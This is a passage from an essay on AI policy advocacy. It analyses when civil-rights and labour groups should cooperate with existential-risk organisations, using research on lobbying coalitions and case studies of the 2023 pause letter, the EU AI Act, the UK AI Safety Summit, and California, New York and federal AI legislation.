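If the civil-rights group depends on the existential-risk organisation's money, and the legislator thinks it would therefore endorse half of the unacceptable bills, its support raises the estimate only to about 37%. Taking a partner's money can thus make a group's endorsement much less useful to that partner, even if the group would have endorsed the bill anyway. This is a particular problem in AI policy, where a few funders support many organisations.

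The legislator must also know that the partners usually disagree. Even Scott Aaronson was at first unaware of the quarrel between ethics and safety researchers, and many legislators probably know less about it than he did. If two AI research institutes sign a joint letter, legislators may see them as two branches of the same lobby. A union or a parents' organisation is more obviously different. Past refusal to cooperate can also make later cooperation more valuable. An ethics researcher who has attacked existential-risk organisations for years could be a persuasive supporter of their bill, because nobody would think the researcher was agreeing with them out of habit.

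### Whether the coalition made the difference

The main weakness of the statistical studies is that varied support may only show that a bill was already acceptable, in which case it might have succeeded without the coalition. Researchers can adjust for a coalition's size or its members' campaign contributions, but they can't easily measure how much a committee chair already liked a bill.

Groups seem to consider their chances before committing themselves. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they see bipartisanship as a sign that the coalition will win. *Policy Influence*, which examines public campaigns aimed at federal agencies, raises a similar possibility about decisions to mobilise supporters. But Dwidar's book cites evidence that groups are more likely to join coalitions when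 their opponents are strong, so these choices could bias the results in either direction.

Another problem is that these studies compare mixed coalitions with uniform ones, so would-be partners who negotiated for months and gave up don't appear as failures. Lorenz's data come from MapLight, an organisation that recorded groups' public positions on bills. Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020) warn in *Large-N bill positions data from MapLight.org* that MapLight's research methods affected which positions it covered. A union that privately got a clause changed and then stayed silent might not appear in the data at all.

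The measures of success also favour compromise. By Junk's measure, a coalition that asks for a weak audit rule and gets it succeeds completely, while a group that demands a ban and gets a strong audit rule does not. Similarly, a bill may clear committee because its supporters removed everything controversial. None of these studies compares the law a coalition won with the law its members could have won otherwise.

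American politics has also changed since the period Lorenz and Dwidar studied. According to Grossmann's *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (2025), interest groups increasingly build coalitions within one party, although broader coalitions have historically been better at changing policy. A cross-party coalition may now impress legislators more because it is rarer, but it is probably also harder to form and more likely to anger each group's usual allies.

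### Unequal partners who disagree about the problem

Social-justice groups have practical reasons to want a richer partner. According to 2007 figures cited in Dwidar's book, fewer than 30% of these groups had legal staff and 25% employed lobbyists, compared with 50% and 54% of mainstream interest groups. A civil-rights group that can't afford a lawyer to draft amendments might borrow one from an existential-risk organisation.

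However, a coalition's success doesn't show how the partners divided the gains. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) comes closest to testing this. It studies how groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor advocate for people with more than one disadvantage, such as poor women of colour, whom these groups often neglect. The groups were more likely to speak up for such people when they worked in coalitions. Coalition work alone did not make that advocacy influential, but diverse and well-financed coalitions had more influence. Weaker constituents therefore don't always lose out in a coalition, but they are much safer in one led by groups whose mission is to help disadvantaged people than in one whose richest member puts preventing extinction first.

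Groups with different reasons can agree more easily when they only want to stop something. In 2018, environmental-justice groups and oil-industry associations both opposed a change in federal rules on selling petrol with 15% ethanol. Present-harms advocates and existential-risk organisations can likewise both oppose a federal override of state AI laws. Writing a new law together is harder because they have to settle definitions they disagree on. The coalition studies are therefore a better guide to joint opposition, or to a single narrow clause, than to a comprehensive AI bill.

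### What hardliners do for moderates

A hardline faction may increase support for a movement's moderates by making them look reasonable, or reduce it by discrediting the whole movement. Researchers call these positive and negative radical flank effects.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, the first on animal rights and the second on climate change. Participants read about one group whose demands and tactics varied, and then about a moderate group whose description was always the same. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either marched peacefully and held teach-ins, or damaged companies' property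 and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

| First group | Average support for the moderate group: animal rights | Average support for the moderate group: climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in each, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 of a standard deviation overall, a small effect. Radical demands did not significantly change that support in either experiment. Participants apparently judged the moderates by contrast with the radical group's tactics, such as throwing stones, but not with its demands. Both radical demands and radical tactics reduced support for the group that adopted them.

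Declining to sign a letter or take a grant is not a radical tactic in this sense, and neither is writing a harsh essay about longtermism. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that refusing to work with existential-risk organisations will make negotiators more popular with the public.

The effect also depends on how the moderates behave. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, found that radical climate activists increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that their own participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which may have sharpened the contrast.

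Other results are mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. In the first, on a dispute over university catering (485 participants), radicals increased support for the moderates. In the second, on fracking (455 participants), radicals lost support themselves without increasing support for the moderates. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause.

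Evidence from real campaigns suggests that any benefit is small or brief. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the radical group Last Generation rose, support for the moderate Fridays for Future rose in news articles and in comments on left-leaning sites but fell in comments on right-leaning ones. These changes did not appear over longer periods.

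*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that the British climate group Just Stop Oil did not turn the public against climate policy, though only 16% of people viewed the group favourably. The paper treats the group's effect on the wider climate movement as unresolved. In a survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Ministers called the Labour Party the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil and cited the group's protests to justify tougher laws against protest. AI companies could try the same tactics against anyone who shares a platform with disruptive protesters.

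The hardliners in AI policy may also be people who fear extinction. If activists blockaded a company's offices to demand an end to AI development, a union asking for audits of hiring software might look modest by comparison. Judging by the Austrian evidence, the union would benefit only if it stayed separate from them. That is a reason to refuse to appear with such activists, but it doesn't apply to an existential-risk organisation that sends lawyers to committee hearings.

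### Whether refusers can help negotiators

Legislators may react to hardliners differently from survey participants, because a hostile campaign can lose them votes. Suppose one civil-rights group joins an existential-risk organisation in negotiating over an AI bill, while another refuses to join and campaigns instead for a ban on police face recognition. The bill's sponsor might offer the first group strong audit rules to show voters that the ban is unnecessary. The first group would then get more because the second had refused.

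This could work only if the refusing group can damage the sponsor and a concession to the negotiators would reduce that damage. A large union could meet the first condition more easily than a scholar with a critical book. The second is not met if the group will campaign just as effectively against the sponsor whatever the bill contains, because a concession would then gain the sponsor little.

The effect of refusal on negotiations also depends on what the refusers attack. A campaign for a face-recognition ban puts pressure on the bill's sponsor. But if the refusing group tells reporters that the negotiating group has sold out its own members, legislators will see that civil-rights groups are divided. The negotiating group's endorsement then no longer reassures legislators that the bill is broadly acceptable, so the existential-risk organisation has less reason to make concessions to win it.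 Refusers who want negotiators to succeed should therefore criticise the bill as too weak without disputing the negotiators' right to bargain.

The two groups could agree on this division of labour in private. Advocates who refuse to work with existential-risk organisations because they think an alliance would be ineffective might accept this, but those who consider any such deal a serious wrong could hardly help someone else make one.

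## Cases of working apart: the pause letter, the EU AI Act and the UK summit

In 2023 existential-risk organisations and present-harms advocates campaigned on AI at the same time, mostly without prior agreement. Governments responded with hearings, a law and a summit. Documents from these episodes show what each side asked for and what it got. They also show that the two sides cooperated more than their public quarrel suggested.

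### The pause letter and the reply

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. If the companies would not quickly agree to a public and verifiable pause, the institute wanted governments to impose one. It also requested more ordinary measures, such as new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated material, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

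The letter's notes first cite the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, and the four researchers who wrote it objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with the letter's call for watermarks, which they had also called for in 2021, and agreed that technology executives should not make decisions about AI alone. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants, gig workers, artists and the workers who filter disturbing output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted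 a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.

Gebru and colleagues complained that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. This was largely fair to the letter, which raised propaganda and job losses only as questions about the future, but less fair to the Future of Life Institute. Two weeks later, the institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) discussed discriminatory credit scoring, proposed strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI, and recommended official records of incidents such as a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error. The two sides now wanted several of the same things from legislators, but there is no sign that they tried to ask for them together.

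On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no specific policy proposal, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it without promising to change anything. The press release added that it was crucial to address the harm people were already experiencing, but this was not in the statement they signed. The Future of Life Institute complained the same day that the companies had shown "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

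### Hearings without a law

The clearest official response to the pause letter came in April from twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the EU's AI Act. They wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with its more alarmist statements. They promised rules for "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products, and called for a world summit on AI. Legislators seldom name an outside campaign when they make such a promise, so their mention of the letter is good evidence that it affected their agenda. But they also cited the public's sudden access to powerful AI, and the Parliament was reportedly already considering such rules.

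The letter's influence is harder to find in Washington. A Senate subcommittee held the first of a series of AI hearings on 16 May, and the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute among ten outside submissions. Senator Josh Hawley said the subcommittee couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". The chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a fake of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. He then listed the risks of disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud, and said that his biggest nightmare was perhaps the loss of millions of jobs.

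Extinction hardly came up at the hearing. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the pause letter, remarked near the end that they had barely discussed long-term risk, and OpenAI's Sam Altman thought the focus on current risks was appropriate. Hawley then asked about the pause, and none of the three witnesses supported it as written. Altman preferred safety standards to a "calendar-clock pause", and Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical. Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and would rather have stopped companies from releasing products to 100 million people without any outside review.

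At this hearing, at least, the letter had not displaced discussion of present harms. But two of the three witnesses worked for AI companies, and none represented a union or a civil-rights group. Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before, according to PBS. In July the subcommittee heard Anthropic's Dario Amodei and two computer scientists who had signed the pause letter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Mitchell, who had attacked the letter, still testified there in September 2024, according to a transcript in Hendrix (2024).

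No company paused, and Congress passed no law on advanced AI in response to the letter. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) lists hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger European draft among the events since the letter, but does not establish that the letter caused them. In the same press release, Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. The letter probably did achieve that, though he was describing the aim six months later.

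In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) partly blame the quarrel for the failure in Congress. They argue that the two camps "are helping clear the field for tech lobbyists" by attacking each other. Senator Chuck Schumer's forums on AI, for example, ended in a document with few concrete recommendations beyond more investment. Arnold and Toner list policies that both camps could support for their own reasons, including better-staffed agencies, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure by companies and clear liability.

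The list is convincing, and much of it was already in both sides' documents in the spring of 2023, but it is less clear that a united campaign would have got any of it into law. Arnold and Toner themselves say that regulating AI over the industry's objections was always going to be hard, and Congress had failed for years to pass laws on social media and privacy without any such quarrel to blame. Gebru and colleagues probably gave up very little by refusing to support the pause, since neither the companies nor the senators were close to accepting it. If the quarrel did any harm, it was more likely to the duller requests for audits and liability, which hardly anyone discussed while the two sides argued about extinction.

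### General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

The AI Act began as a law about particular uses of AI. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 imposed heavy requirements on systems for purposes such as sorting job applicants, but effectively exempted general-purpose systems. A company could therefore have supplied the model for a hiring tool and left the business that adapted it to meet all the requirements.

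The Future of Life Institute began pressing the EU to close this gap in 2021. It expected general-purpose systems to become more capable and more dangerous, but it also used examples that its critics would have recognised. According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, the institute's August 2021 paper cited GPT-3, an early language model that often linked Muslims with shootings and bombs. In May 2022 the institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) made detailed recommendations on the articles about general-purpose systems.

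At this stage the Future of Life Institute was working with other organisations. In June 2022 Risto Uuk of the institute and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wrote *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, which argued that the law's new article on general-purpose AI still failed to deal with the harm these systems cause. In October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the institute published an open letter with ten civil-society organisations, including the digital-rights groups EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reports that they wanted developers and users to share the duties according to their control, resources and capabilities.

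National governments agreed their own version of the Act that December. It gave developers some duties but exempted those whose instructions prohibited high-risk uses. A second group of advocates, led by the AI Now Institute and DAIR, criticised this exemption in April 2023. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, argued that developers' choices of data and design cause discrimination and breaches of privacy that businesses further down the supply chain cannot fix. They also warned against defining general-purpose AI as chatbots, because a statistical model that predicts health risks or allocates welfare benefits can do as much harm.

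More than 50 people and organisations signed this brief, including Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and six staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Gebru were therefore asking for the same changes to a law six weeks before his organisation published its statement on extinction. Nobody from the Future of Life Institute signed, and it is unclear whether anyone asked them to.

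AlgorithmWatch also signed the brief. In the same announcement, it called warnings of human extinction baseless and said it would not support the pause letter because a six-month break would do nothing about harm already under way. It had refused one existential-risk organisation's campaign but joined the director of another in signing the brief. These decisions were consistent because the brief did not require signatories to take a position on extinction.

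Both sides defended the rules in the final negotiations. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, argued that Europe's success in AI would depend on computing power, data and talent, not on regulation. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* repeated the demand to remove the exception for disclaimers. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which had young AI companies to protect, proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties on model developers. In a letter organised by Avaaz, rights groups told negotiators to resist voluntary codes and claimed the support of nearly 240,000 Europeans. But many rights groups were more worried about other parts of the Act. *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), an open letter published that October, concentrated on policing, migration and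 national security.

The binding duties survived, and the Act became law in 2024. It met most of the brief's demands at least partly:

| Demand in the brief | Result in the Act |
|---|---|
| A broad definition that is not confined to chatbots | The Act covers models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's guidelines apply this mainly to large generative models, which leaves out the welfare and health models in the brief. |
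| Duties for the original developer | Developers must document their models, inform businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. |
| No escape through a legal disclaimer | A disclaimer does not remove these duties. But a supplier that rules out high-risk uses need not help a customer who adapts its system for one. |
| No narrow tests, and wide consultation on methods | Developers of the most powerful models do much of the testing themselves. About 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the code that explains how. |

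The Act covers these systems by default and makes their creators share responsibility, as the Future of Life Institute had wanted. It also has rules for models that pose "systemic risk", which is closer to the institute's main concern. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The institute had also recommended that an independent auditor certify a model before its release, but the Act does not require this. In 2025 the Commission also abandoned a separate directive on AI liability.

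The release of ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation for these rules. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues themselves wrote that the new chatbots and image generators had brought "renewed urgency" to the question, and members of the European Parliament gave a similar reason for acting. But governments were already discussing an article on general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT came out. The early campaign may have helped to bring the subject into the negotiations, and ChatGPT then made it hard to remove. Industry lobbying probably best explains why the strictest duties apply to so few models.

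The Commission published the details in July 2025 in a Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had signed the brief, was a vice-chair of another. Companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks from their most powerful models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not on this list. Companies have to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have much more freedom to decide that none applies. Civil-society groups had objected when an earlier draft made this change.

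Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and declined those on transparency and copyright, while Meta refused the whole code. A company can evidently find duties concerning catastrophic risk easier to accept than duties to disclose what it trained its models on. This supports AlgorithmWatch's argument that talk of existential risk puts little burden on companies, though Meta's refusal shows that not every company thinks so.

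In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, which matter most to many present-harms advocates. These rules cover AI in hiring, credit and policing, among other things, and were due to apply from August 2026. In spring 2026 the Parliament and national governments both backed new dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. The duties on model developers, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in place. Companies had complained about the cost of the high-risk rules, and the technical standards for them were late. There is no evidence that existential-risk organisations asked for the delay.

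Present-harms advocates and existential-risk organisations did not need an alliance to get general-purpose AI into the Act, because legislators could meet both sides' demands. However, the case is an imperfect test of working apart, since rights groups and the Future of Life Institute had lobbied together in 2022 and people from both sides signed the 2023 brief. Separate campaigns also seem to have served present-harms advocates better while legislators were deciding whether to regulate than when experts were deciding which risks came first. An ally inside the drafting groups might have argued for keeping discrimination on the compulsory list, but only if present-harms advocates had secured a promise to do so beforehand.

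### The UK summit and its institute

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and kept its subject narrow from the start. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said the summit was "aimed specifically at frontier AI", meaning the largest and potentially riskiest models, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios he was "pretty hopeful" that the British process was now the best chance of slowing AI development. His institute sent the organisers recommendations.

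Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told the prime minister in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public control of data, coordinated the letter, and the signatories included Amnesty International and the main American union federation. They objected that the government was holding a closed event about speculative risks with the companies that built the systems, while leaving out the workers and communities AI affected most. They wanted a place in the discussion and attention to problems such as dismissal by algorithm and biased loan decisions, but did not ask for a ban or a pause.

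The government's list of participants included some present-harms advocates (the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation), along with the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. It included no trade union, though the unions had not refused to take part. The government invited AI Now even though its staff had criticised existential-risk organisations for years. An alliance with the Future of Life Institute might not have helped the unions much, because the institute was itself a guest. Tegmark had called in September for "every concerned party" to have a seat, with no second-tier participants, though he may have been thinking mainly of China, whose invitation was controversial.

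AI Now attended the summit but did not control the programme, which was mostly about extreme risks. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU mentioned fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias, but they agreed to concentrate on frontier AI and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The existential-risk organisations got their subject onto the world's agenda, but the declaration created no legal duties, so they did not get the slowdown Aguirre had hoped for. A few months later, in *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) applauded the summit but wrote that the most powerful systems were "still largely ungoverned".

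The summit's lasting result was the AI Safety Institute, which the government built from an existing taskforce. Its staff tested advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for signs that people might lose control of them. They also studied AI's effects on society. The institute had no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, and depended on companies' cooperation. Still, it gave the government a well-paid technical staff working on extreme risks, and present-harms advocates got nothing comparable from the summit.

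In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The present-harms side lost most from this, because bias was one of its central concerns, although the new remit did include a present harm that child-safety groups work on. The existential-risk side lost the word "safety" from the name, but the institute kept most of the work that side supported, including research on loss of control.

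Present-harms advocates lost ground in Britain more because of the government's own aims than because they stayed outside. The government wanted a distinctive role for Britain after Brexit, and the EU was already writing general rules for AI. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the heads of the three leading laboratories had met the prime minister in May 2023, shortly before he announced the summit. The change of name came days after the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation of AI at the next large summit, in Paris, when the British government was trying to stay on good terms with the Trump administration. None of these factors depended on how well British unions worked with people who feared extinction.

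The Paris summit supports the same conclusion. Its French hosts focused the programme on jobs, culture and AI for the public good, and gave much less time to extreme risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a missed opportunity, as the unions had called Bletchley. Present-harms advocates had not allied with existential-risk organisations between the two summits, but the new host had different priorities.

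## Cases of working together: laws and votes in the United States

In Britain and France, the host government largely decided which risks a summit discussed, whatever alliances advocates had made. American legislatures give outsiders more chances to change the result, because a bill has to pass several committees and votes before it reaches a governor or president. Since 2024, existential-risk organisations have worked with unions, child-safety groups, artists and consumer groups on several bills. They have won state laws on advanced AI and helped block federal attempts to override them, but they have not yet got a law of their own through Congress.

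### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and would have needed outside audits and a way to shut a model down.

Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Economic Security California Action campaigns for guaranteed income and against monopolies. Encode Justice, now Encode AI, is a youth organisation that began in 2020 by opposing a ballot measure to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. The sponsors therefore already had a mix of concerns, though none was a union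 or a leading ethics institute.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 100 people in film and television later joined the bill's supporters and asked the governor to sign it. Google, Meta, OpenAI, technology investors and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it. In August the legislature removed a proposed state agency for advanced models from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for such changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

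Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He complained that it singled out the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. Present-harms advocates had often made similar criticisms of existential-risk proposals. But Newsom was also under heavy pressure from companies and members of his own party, so these objections may not have decided the matter.

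Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The first version kept only the vetoed bill's protection for employees who report dangers and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. In June, experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Wiener added both requirements, and Newsom signed the bill in September.

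| Provision | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 as signed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yes, every year from 2026 | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, usually within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
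| CalCompute | Yes | Yes, if the legislature funds it |

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. The Secure AI Project, which works on laws against catastrophic risk, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor for SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Much the same coalition had failed the year before, so the coalition alone cannot explain SB 53's success. SB 53 required far less of companies, and it followed the advice of the governor's own experts.

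The existential-risk side gave up the most between the two bills, and the provisions that remained can require little in practice. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, observes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices in little detail. Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk at LawAI, a legal research institute, still thinks California was right to start with a light law.

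SB 53 kept the clauses that partners such as Economic Security California Action could most easily claim as their own. But two weeks after signing it, Newsom vetoed two bills that mattered more to other present-harms advocates. Unions wanted one of them, the No Robo Bosses Act. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, had sponsored the other, AB 1064, which would have restricted chatbots for children. There is no sign that anyone traded these bills for SB 53, but a union that had used up its influence with the governor on SB 53 might have regretted doing so.

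### New York's RAISE Act

Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored New York's RAISE Act, with support from Encode and the Secure AI Project. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

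Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken the bill. In December, more than 150 parents asked her to sign it unchanged, in a letter organised by ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project. The bill contained nothing specific to children, so the parents may have cared more about establishing that a state could regulate AI companies at all.

Hochul signed the bill that month after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with California's. They also created an office for AI in the state's financial regulator. Bullock calls the two states' transparency rules substantially identical, but notes that New York's regulator has some power to write further rules, which could give the law more force.

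The parents and the existential-risk organisations together did not get the bill they had asked for. They may have helped to prevent a veto, though the governor also had a ready compromise in SB 53, which large companies had already begun to accept. A third state, Illinois, went further in 2026 by requiring audits, which California had dropped. Advocates could therefore recover in one state a provision they had lost in another, as long as Congress left the states free to pass such laws.

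### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Overriding state laws with a federal law is called pre-emption. This clause was unusually sweeping because it would have replaced state AI laws with, in Bullock's words, "essentially nothing".

Supporters of the ban on state AI laws argued that companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, warning that a patchwork of state laws would crush start-ups. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the committee, tied the ban to federal money for broadband.

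The ban threatened state laws of every kind, so groups with little else in common had a reason to oppose it. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group concerned with AI safety, worked against it alongside unions and consumer groups. In an undated letter against a moratorium, Common Sense Media, Encode and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation based their case on protecting children and defended states' constitutional authority, which did not require them to agree about extinction.

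Republican state officials probably mattered more to the result. Forty attorneys general from both parties had objected to the ban, and seventeen Republican governors asked Senate leaders to remove it. Musicians also had an ally in Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act to stop people from copying a performer's voice with AI.

Blackburn briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the ban that would have exempted laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. But the exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Child-safety groups and conservative activists thought this would make the exemption worthless, and Blackburn withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban.

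The vote makes the opposition look more united than it was, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he had lost. In *The Devil You Know*, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht thinks that the "tech right", meaning the technology industry's allies around President Trump, didn't fight hard for the ban because they expected to lose once it attracted wide attention. Existential-risk organisations supplied lobbyists and helped to coordinate the campaign, but the governors, Blackburn and the industry's half-hearted defence might have been enough to defeat the ban without them.

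House leaders revived pre-emption that autumn and tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. After objections from state officials and legislators in both parties, the text Congress released on 7 December omitted it. Four days later President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too onerous. States with such laws risked losing some broadband money.

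An executive order cannot override state laws by itself, so the order also called for a federal law to do so. The proposed law would exempt child-safety laws, as the compromise with Blackburn had promised to do, but neither offered a similar exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. Child-safety groups therefore had more opportunity in 2025 to abandon the existential-risk organisations than those organisations had to abandon them. Many child-safety groups kept opposing pre-emption, probably because they distrusted the exemptions and were loyal to their allies.

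### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act with four co-sponsors. The bill offered existential-risk organisations much of what they wanted in return for pre-emption. According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan joined him because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

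Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of property damage. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day. The draft also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, $100 million a year and the power to write rules for licensed outside auditors. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years.

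The sponsors described this as narrow, because states could still regulate how people used AI. Bullock thinks courts would have read it more broadly. Federal law barred California from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court held that the state also could not ban the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. A state might order companies not to offer a chatbot that has sexual conversations with children. If a company could comply only by changing how it trains the model, a court could similarly treat the order as a rule about development and strike it down.

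More than 100 organisations made almost the same argument in a letter on Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. They added that years of litigation could deter a state attorney general with a small budget, even if AI companies did not win such cases. The signatories included the AI Now Institute, several large unions, the Writers Guild of America West, musicians' organisations, civil-rights groups and parents who campaign on online harm. The Alliance for Secure AI, which is mainly concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also signed.

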